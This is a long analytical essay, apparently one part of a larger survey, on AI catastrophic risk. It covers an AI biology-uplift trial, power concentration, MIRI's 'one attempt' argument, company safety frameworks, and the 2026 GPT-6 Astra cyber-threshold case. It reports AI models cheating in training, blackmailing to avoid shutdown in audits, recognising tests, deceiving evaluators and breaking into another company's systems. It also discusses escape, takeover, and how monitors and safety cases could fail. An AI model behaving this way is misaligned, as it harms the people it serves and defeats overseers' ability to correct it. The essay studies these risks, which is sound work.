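The best public evidence comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little lab experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

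Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a large effect. In an analysis they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. People with AI got further through the work, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

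If a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory applied fully to the invented example, the risk from 10,000 people would rise from 1.0% to 1.4% a year. The gain might be smaller for an attacker, who would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied. It might also be larger, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

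Developers took a more cautious view of models from the same period. Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It added those safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had that capability. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model gave such people substantial help. The trial is consistent with their caution, because its results did not rule out a doubling of success.

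A company can enforce such safeguards only while the model stays on its own servers. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on extra training and made an open-weight model far more willing to help with pandemic agents. That result concerns what the model would tell people, but the later trial suggests that much of the difficulty lies in carrying out the advice.

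Open-weight models can follow closed ones quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. One four-month gap does not establish a steady lag, but falling prices also suggest that new capabilities spread fast. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), running a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late 2022, and running a better one cost about $0.04 less than three years later. Prices fell roughly tenfold a year, and if that continued, a task that cost $10 million in computing today would cost $1,000 in four years. A company that refuses to sell a dangerous capability may delay its spread by only a few years, unless other companies and governments refuse too.

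### The danger of keeping power in few hands

Given the table, an obvious remedy is to limit how many people have access. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. AI companies could similarly reserve their most capable models for customers they have vetted.

These measures stop working if the ingredients of a disaster are already everywhere. For that case, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. He mostly sets aside the objections, but says this does not mean they are weak. The most serious objection is that whoever ran the system would have enormous power over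 everyone else.

A company or government with the only superintelligence could take power without the cameras. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, among the main dangers of rapid progress in AI. Coup leaders have so far needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the country running, any of whom may refuse. AI systems able to fight and administer could remove that check. A leader could order them to obey nobody else, or an engineer could secretly train them to be loyal to him while they appeared to serve the state. Nielsen observes in a footnote that the United States has never had a military coup despite its strong armed forces, and suggests that people should understand why. If part of the reason is that thousands of soldiers would have to join in, an automated army would remove that protection.

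To prevent such a takeover, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This conflicts with limiting the number of holders, the remedy for easy destruction, so the right number depends on which danger is greater. The wish to dominate other people is much more common than the wish to kill them all. If the sole controller of a superintelligence has a 1% chance each year of using it to seize power, the risk is about the same as that from 10,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Several controllers could check one another, though they might also race or fight.

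The conflict is less severe than it appears, because "many parties" could mean dozens of accountable companies and governments rather than millions of anonymous users. A company could also offer a model to everyone for ordinary work while restricting its most dangerous uses. But that again raises the question of who decides which uses to restrict, and Nielsen doubts that people will agree on an answer.

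### Defences, bottlenecks and institutions

Even if every possible technology will eventually exist, people may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, it would be better to improve monitoring of disease outbreaks before anyone can easily engineer a pandemic, and if a defence does arrive after the threat, a shorter gap is better. He warns that this offers no lasting solution if attack stays easier than defence however far technology advances.

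Fire protection shows that defence can work well but cost a lot. By an estimate that Nielsen quotes, the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire in 2014 and lost $55 billion to it. People achieved this by changing houses and adding alarms and fire services, rather than by making matches that can't burn a house down. In *Which Future?* Nielsen credits Carl Shulman with the observation that laboratory space built to contain dangerous microbes costs only a small multiple of what ordinary property costs in San Francisco. The comparison suggests that a rich society could protect its buildings from airborne disease if it had to. The difficulty is time, since people have been learning to contain fires for thousands of years.

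Physical bottlenecks might provide some of that time. A superintelligence would still need to run experiments, some of which take years, and a person with its instructions would still need equipment and practical skill. Nielsen accepts that no system could remove every bottleneck, but he expects a superintelligence to remove many of today's before it meets new ones. The trial in biology suggests that practical skill is a barrier now, though robots that could do the laboratory work would lower it. Scarce materials are another barrier. The need for fissile material has helped keep nuclear weapons out of private hands, but governments can control a material only if it is rare and few people need it for anything else.

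Institutions have also coped with large increases in destructive power before. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. Nielsen acknowledges that someone in 5000 BCE who learned that each person's power to destroy would one day grow a thousandfold would have expected ruin. Instead, societies developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers, which are imperfect but helped a great deal. But he thinks it would be foolish to assume that institutions will improve fast enough again.

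*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to share that worry. It argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. If people still thought and met at their usual speed, they would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each invention. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. AI advisers could make up some of the lost time, but a government would have to trust and use them, and some dangers may arrive before the advisers are good enough.

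A more ambitious reply is to have an aligned superintelligence provide the protection. Its developers could train it to refuse to create any technology that institutions could not yet handle, and perhaps to stop others from creating it. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes made a version of this argument to Nielsen, saying that if one system is going to dominate the world, then aligning it is the goal after all. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a means to safety rather than the goal, and that companies would supply it without outside help. If no system dominates, he expects several parties to build superintelligences with conflicting aims. His claim that control is not enough for safety is therefore strongest in a world with many superintelligences. In a world with only one, the danger from its users depends on who gives it orders, because the same aligned system could protect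 people or serve a tyrant perfectly.

### Nielsen's uncertainty about what to do

Asked what people should do instead of alignment research, Nielsen replies, "I wish I knew." He suggests that anyone choosing a project ask whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, above all in governance and defence. On that basis, he favours new institutions, protective technologies and efforts to pause or slow AI.

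His own proposals run into the conflict over access. He leans towards publishing the weights of frontier models, reluctantly and with low confidence, because outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. But publishing weights spreads dangerous capabilities, and his main argument is that they spread too easily. He also admits that people working on defences will increasingly depend on AI, which will strengthen the companies they hope to counterbalance.

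Nielsen stops short of claiming that the danger is inherently unmanageable. That would be true only if there were a dominant recipe for ruin, one that no other technology or institution could counter, and nobody has shown that such a recipe exists. In *Which Future?* Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, because the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could do terrible damage but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense, and he thinks bioengineering has since made smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction. He sees no complete route to safety, only many small steps toward it, but he says achieving safety isn't obviously harder than building superintelligence.

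## The view that control is possible but the first attempt must succeed

Like von Neumann, Nielsen hopes for safety through many small steps. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, think one of those steps cannot be small. They argue that if AI keeps advancing, people will eventually build systems able to take over the world, and the measures meant to make those systems safe will have to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

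The book's title leaves out a condition that MIRI states elsewhere. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". MIRI's Aaron Scher attached the same condition when he spoke to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State. MIRI's leaders have put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively. Scher cited a survey in which the typical AI researcher put it at about 10%.

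### Two meanings of "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that "impossible" can mean either "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had only ever meant the second.

Perpetual motion was one of his examples of the first. Physicists understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will run for ever. People who are confused about a subject can't prove that a problem is impossible, and one that looks hopeless to them may look easier after a few years' work. Nobody understands minds as well as physicists understand gears, which is another reason to doubt Yampolskiy's comparison. But nobody can promise that controlling AI is possible either.

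Yudkowsky had tested a smaller "impossibility" himself by playing an AI sealed in a computer, with money at stake, against people who were sure that nothing it said could persuade them to release it. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) he reports that he won three games out of five. Three players had clearly been too confident, but the games are weak evidence about confining a real AI because he has kept the conversations secret. In the same essay he calls building a friendly AI impossible in the looser sense and allows that it may be beyond human ability. But he also writes, "It's not truly impossible; I can see that much", so MIRI's claim is that superintelligence is not manageable yet.

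### From training to the decisive case

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals directly, and systems with different goals can produce the same outputs. MIRI's researchers compare this to training a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns which actions get it whipped, but it does not come to care whether the keeper lives. The researchers also point to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food because that taste once led them to good nutrition. It now leads them to junk food.

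Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, finds the comparison with evolution weak. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests comparing training to animal breeding instead, because developers, like breeders, can choose what to select for. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across today's range of human behaviour, though breeding might fail far beyond that range. But he agrees with MIRI that once a system is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to behave well in training, since good behaviour preserves its influence.

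This makes the results of tests hard to interpret. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) points out that you can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a patient thief would repay the ten dollars too. Developers have the same problem because they can safely experiment only on systems too weak to take over, and a system that reasons well will know it is too weak. They might look inside the system for signs of bad intent, but MIRI's researchers fear that training against those signs would teach it to hide them. Tests on weaker models are more informative about ordinary mistakes, which no one is trying to conceal, than about aims a system might be hiding.

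Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in his review of the book that once AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried, methods developed before that point have to work on the first try. A misaligned superintelligence might, for example, copy itself across the internet, where nobody could unplug it. It would also have a reason to stop people from correcting its goals, because the change would be a loss when judged by the goals it already had.

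Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story of human extinction, but they write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction". Their argument requires only that some errors would be fatal, however that happens. It doesn't require everything to happen at once. Yudkowsky uses "one attempt" to mean that the project as a whole cannot be repeated, and he complains that critics take it to mean that nobody can learn from earlier systems. Similarly, the founder of a shoe company can make dozens of bad shoes before a good one, but she usually gets only one chance to build the company.

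### Space probes, reactors and computer security

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Engineers had built the lander to accept new software by radio in case of such trouble, and in November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Any correction had to arrive through that antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky argues that the radio link let engineers fix some faults but the lander itself remained out of reach. Similarly, an AI system's off switch may help with many errors but fail if an error disables the switch itself.

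NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce those eleven months. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their own models far less well than NASA understood the probe.

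The two losses show that able engineers with sound theories can still fail when conditions change, but not how often. Viking 1 itself had landed safely on its first attempt. Yudkowsky explains such successes by saying that good engineers choose projects they understand. He writes that they would refuse to make a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because science has no good enough theory of how it would work. The comparison with space probes may also make the AI problem look too easy, since a probe doesn't try to outwit its makers and NASA could learn from each one it lost.

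The reactor at Chernobyl ran for years before it exploded during a safety test in 1986, although its designers had written an explanation of why it would not. They had learned too little about abnormal conditions from its normal operation. But Chernobyl is a poor example of a project with only one attempt, because engineers modified other reactors of the same design and several ran for decades afterwards.

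The third comparison is with computer security, where safeguards face an intelligent opponent. Attackers search for the one unusual input that a programmer overlooked, so they can exploit a flaw that would almost never be triggered by chance. If a superintelligence wanted to escape its restrictions, it could search for rare flaws too. This supports MIRI's view that an intelligent opponent will find holes in a safeguard. But companies usually repair security flaws after an attack, and the internet survives many breaches. Whether people could repair a safeguard after a superintelligence got past it depends on how much damage the superintelligence could do first.

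### Whether there is a sharp before and after

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try but denies that people can learn nothing about alignment before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating the two claims. He expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so they would never have to extend their methods from weak systems to strong ones in one drastic step. Before any AI can overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones should already be speeding up research, including alignment research. Researchers could also study deception in those weaker systems.

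In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the situation as a series of risks. Each level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and people can reduce that chance by preparing with the weaker systems they already have. The series ends when a catastrophe occurs or when people can hand the problem to AI systems that will deal with it properly.

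An example with invented numbers illustrates how he and MIRI disagree. If there are five levels with a 20% risk at each, the chance of getting through them all is 33%, and preparation that halves every risk raises it to 59%. If the first four levels carry a risk of 1% each and the fifth carries 90%, the chance is just under 10%, and removing the first four risks entirely raises it only to 10%. MIRI's view is closer to the second case. Work on weaker systems would then matter only if it reduced the risk at the last level, and the two sides disagree about whether it would.

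Yudkowsky doesn't think gradual progress removes the problem. He imagines a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, what its keepers learned while it was small must work the first time it is strong enough to do so. He also points to the German invasion of France in 1940. The German units crossed the border one after another, but the French still didn't have time to learn from the first units and rebuild their defences. French commanders had expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and probably a week, which they thought would give them enough time to move troops into place.

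Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agrees that moving from safe to dangerous conditions always carries some risk, but he denies that this makes failure likely. He argues that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that the move matters only if some difference between the two places affects how the machine works. Yudkowsky replied by supposing that 24 things change when AI becomes able to take over. Researchers might notice 12 of them in weaker systems and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. The chance of surviving all six is 53% if each independently has a 10% chance of being fatal, and under 2% if each has a 50% chance.

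No one knows which figure is closer. Marks calls this a quantitative disagreement about how useful preparation is, and he says *Irretrievability* does not help settle it. That seems fair. Yudkowsky's historical cases make it plausible that a bad enough error would be final, but his confidence that developers will make such an error rests on his other arguments about how training works and how poorly people understand the result.

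Christiano's own forecast supports part of MIRI's case. He thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world will probably become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and possibly within months. He also expects companies to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. One commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects AI to improve gradually and then jump, because it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research alone but is not yet much more competent than people. If so, researchers would have little time with AI that is strong enough to help them but too weak to take over.

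That time is most valuable if weaker systems have the same faults in milder form. TVW mentions reports of models trying to deceive their evaluators, which is some sign that they do. MIRI worries that developers will correct the behaviour they can see and mistake the improvement for a change in the system's aims. Christiano agrees that anyone who fails to solve deception will not notice the other problems. But if researchers solve it while systems are weak, they can then study the rest.

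Others hope that many superintelligences will keep one another in check, with the law-abiding ones stopping any that go rogue. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky answers that this plan must still work the first time, because nobody could try another if it failed. He also expects unaligned superintelligences to bargain until none of them could gain without another losing. Since none of them would care about people, they would have no reason to spare the Earth or its sunlight. This second argument is much weaker if even one powerful system does care about people, because that system could make human survival a condition of the bargain.

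Even a successful first attempt may not be enough. Another commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that superintelligences will probably keep building more intelligent successors, so their concern for people would have to survive every redesign. This resembles Yampolskiy's objection to a perpetual safety device. A first success would solve MIRI's problem only if the successful system were much better than people at keeping its successors safe.

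### What MIRI thinks the time would be for

MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence until a scientific consensus exists that people can do so without destroying themselves. Yudkowsky does not think a couple of extra years of testing would be enough. He doubts that even two-thirds of the safety ideas developed on harmless systems would work on the first dangerous one, and says two-thirds would be too few anyway. MIRI's researchers do not trust a well-funded crash programme either, partly because it would be hard to find enough experts who could tell a sound solution from a lethal one.

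They think the time would have to go into understanding how AI systems work. Yudkowsky compares today's developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict which new ones would. A team designing a space probe starts with a plan that should work for well-understood reasons, then spends years looking for surprises that could make it fail. To reach that starting point, AI researchers would need a theory that connects a system's training with what it will do once it is able to take over. MIRI's researchers believe AI without today's defects is possible in principle, but they regard it as a long-term hope. Yudkowsky has also written about using the time to raise human intelligence by means other than AI.

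Better understanding would improve the odds that the first attempt succeeds, but it would not allow a second attempt. MIRI's researchers accept that any theory would get its first full test only when a system could actually take over. NASA had the relevant theory for Mars Observer, and the mission still failed. Adler says the only safe way to build superintelligence would be to "100% know you will succeed". No delay could be long enough to meet that standard. It is easier to imagine scientists reaching a consensus, but they would still have to agree on what chance of extinction is low enough to accept. Christiano and Marks would want to spend much of any delay experimenting on successively stronger systems. If those experiments are as informative as they expect, researchers who stopped at today's models would lack some of the evidence they need.

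## The view that engineering can hold the risk down as capability grows

Christiano and Marks expect to learn a lot from a series of gradually stronger systems, and the leading AI companies have built their safety plans on the same expectation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly assumes that AI will not suddenly become much more capable without a large increase in computing power or research effort. If that is right, each model will resemble the last closely enough for engineers to find and repair its new faults before they build the next. Progress could still be alarmingly fast, since companies can increase computing power and research effort very quickly.

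Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* described three possible scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods were nearly enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate one, catastrophe was plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody could control a system much more capable than people or give it human values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic promised to raise the alarm if the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario. It also admitted that this scenario might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, in which case the alarm would come late.

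### Reasons for hope at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a view close to the intermediate one in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He accepts that they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. But he thinks people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and carefully, and writes that "our odds are good". His company's future depends on his being right about this, so his reasons deserve more weight than his confidence.

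He rejects the argument that, because power helps with almost any goal, training will inevitably produce systems that seek it. He thinks this wrongly assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal. Models learn many humanlike characters from an enormous amount of human writing, and he believes later training mostly selects among these. An experiment at Anthropic shows why he trusts experiments more than theory. Researchers told a version of Claude not to cheat in training, then put it in environments where it could. It cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways too, as if it had decided it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling it to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

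Few people would have predicted the fault or worked out that remedy in advance. Amodei thinks training probably contains a vast number of similar traps, some of which may become visible only when it is too late. He expects them to be especially likely when AI goes from being less powerful than people to more powerful. MIRI has a similar worry about the first critical attempt, but Amodei regards failure there as a risk rather than the likely outcome.

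He therefore wants several kinds of defence. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a long document explaining the values it should have, and aims to produce a steady character rather than obedience to a list of rules. Its researchers also study the model's internal calculations, hoping to find bad intentions that its behaviour does not reveal. They monitor models in use and publish what goes wrong. Amodei also wants laws, because the least careful company can endanger everyone. This part of the plan worries him most.

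Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, bases his optimism on a change during 2025. Early that year, models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) were lying and cheating on programming tests, and he wrote an anxious memo to his colleagues. By January 2026, he thought the memo had been too pessimistic, as he explains in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Anthropic's best overall measure of a model's behavior is an automated audit, in which one AI puts the model into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges what it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data had nearly eliminated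 one family of faults, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

Such an audit can miss what a model would do in real use. Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and Amodei reports that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internals to make it believe it was not being evaluated. Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect it was being tested, and removed it. The finished model was less suspicious and behaved better, which is good evidence that it was not behaving well merely because it suspected a test. But this evidence depends on researchers being able to tell when a model suspects a test, which may become harder as models grow more capable.

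Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's, agrees that today's models are fairly well aligned but doubts that this reveals much about later ones. Hubinger (2025) points out in *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* that engineers have so far repaired only faults they could see. They have not yet had to supervise systems that understand more than they do, or to tell a model that is good from one that behaves well for some other reason. He is particularly worried about training models on long real-world tasks, where gaining resources and influence would often improve their scores. He thinks the evidence so far does not rule out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, rather than only as hard as building a steam engine. A reader replied that there is already some evidence about the hard part, because artificial intelligence has turned out to look humanlike rather than like the ruthless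 optimisation that earlier pessimists had predicted.

Hubinger's objection is compatible with the engineering view, since engineers did get people to the Moon, but it is a reason not to assume that the progress of 2025 will continue by itself. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read what models produce, and that the hard problem remains unsolved. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and calls patching one fault after another a time bomb. He would be right if each patch hid a deeper fault, but if the patches correct the model's character, as Amodei hopes, they would make it safer.

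Models' behaviour also has to improve fast enough to keep up with the stakes. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are better aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model breaks its instructions half as often per task as the old one but does ten times as many tasks, it will break them five times as often in total, and the tasks may be more important. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks a serious effort, with international coordination and heavy investment, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He regards this as a reason to try hard, though it is still far more risk than anyone would accept from a power station.

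### Thresholds and safety cases

The companies' safety plans turn this general hope into a routine. Engineers test a new model for dangerous capabilities and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. If the model has reached that level, they add the safeguards and argue that these are sufficient. They then release the model in stages, fix problems as they appear, and repeat the process with the next model.

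OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. It also needs safeguards during development if a model has "Critical" capability, which could open entirely new routes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for a similar purpose. With these thresholds, companies can spend less effort on models too weak to do serious damage, and they commit to a decision before they have a finished product they are eager to sell.

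The company can weaken that commitment by moving the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 update removed persuasion from the framework and left it to the company's usage rules and investigations. OpenAI may have had good reason, and a framework that never changed would soon be useless, because models become too capable for the existing tests. But the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Outsiders would find it easier to trust a change if someone with nothing to gain from the release had to approve it.

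A safety case exposes such judgements to criticism. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines it as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, and notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties safety to a given context in its definition. A company might show that a model is safe for programmers to use on the company's own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Almost none of that argument would hold if the company published the weights.

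### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI took its model GPT-6 Astra through this routine in August and September 2026. In February it had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

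Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But its training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it built an attack on a well-protected browser that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system to take full control of the machine.

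OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that on 7 August it had decided it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. It had already tightened its controls by then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI extended in August to all of Astra's work with tools. Under the rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the work it covers.

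The safeguards had to address both people who might misuse Astra and Astra acting without permission. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds automatic filters and restricts the model further for accounts it considers risky, which makes repeated attempts harder and more noticeable.

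The other test was prompted by an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from that test and placed tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that misbehaves rarely could also show no misbehaviour in a test, just as ten years can pass safely despite a yearly risk of 1%. Astra might also have avoided the targets because it recognised the trap.

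OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable and began releasing Astra on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. It warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In the next round of the routine, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

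The routine found a dangerous capability before the public could use it, and OpenAI suffered real setbacks as a result. But OpenAI made every important measurement and decision itself. Astra also already had the capability by the time the tests detected it, even though a Critical model is supposed to have safeguards throughout its development. The July incident had shown the same gap. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but they did not cover the internal test the agents were taking.

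### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed closing that gap by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

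The argument would have to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the planned measures. Engineers would look for training exercises that reward cheating. They would also track how often the model recognises a test, and the run could not continue if that rate passed a set limit. The automatic graders would not see the model's written reasoning, because training on it could teach the model to hide bad intentions, as MIRI fears. Partly trained versions of the model would attack their own containment so that engineers could find its weaknesses, and records of agents' actions would go into storage that nobody could edit.

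OpenAI also wants to make it easier to object to a training run or stop it. *OpenAI Releases AI Training Safety Guidelines*, Bu Shuqing's 2026 report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes a "dissent report", in which someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond, and then senior managers review the case. Each of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to an urgent alert during training, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the safety case, every affected run is supposed to stop.

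These rules cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model by employees or customers. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had described a wider scheme in which a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet rely on their alignment. As a model gains more freedom, the company relies less on containment and more on the model's good behaviour.

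In November, Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, began an outside review of four claims at OpenAI that illustrate what a safety case might have to establish. The claims are that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The fourth claim is a backup for the first three, since people might still be able to manage a disloyal model if they could see what it was planning. But a model that knew when people were watching and could hide its reasoning would defeat the last three checks at once, so the strength of the case depends on whether the claims would fail separately or together.

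In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the review but complains that Apollo and three other groups have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals limit its conclusions. This is much better than a company assessing its own work, but weaker than oversight by an aviation regulator, which can ground an aircraft.

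### Using AI to do the safety research

The routine assumes that people can understand the model they are testing. Once people can't, the companies plan to have AI take over much of the research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

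Leike has since moved to Anthropic but still makes the argument. He accepts that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but he thinks people have the easier task of building a system that does alignment research as well as they do and that they can trust to do it. Researchers could judge its work because it would be at about their own level and in the subject they know best. If people could ever solve the problem, such a system could too, and it could work much faster.

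He sees this system emerging gradually from existing ones. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code on his team, running routine experiments and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers in the field said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff rather than lose their AI tools. A manager who would give up a quarter of the team presumably thinks the tools make everyone else at least a third more productive, which is a useful gain but far short of an automated researcher.

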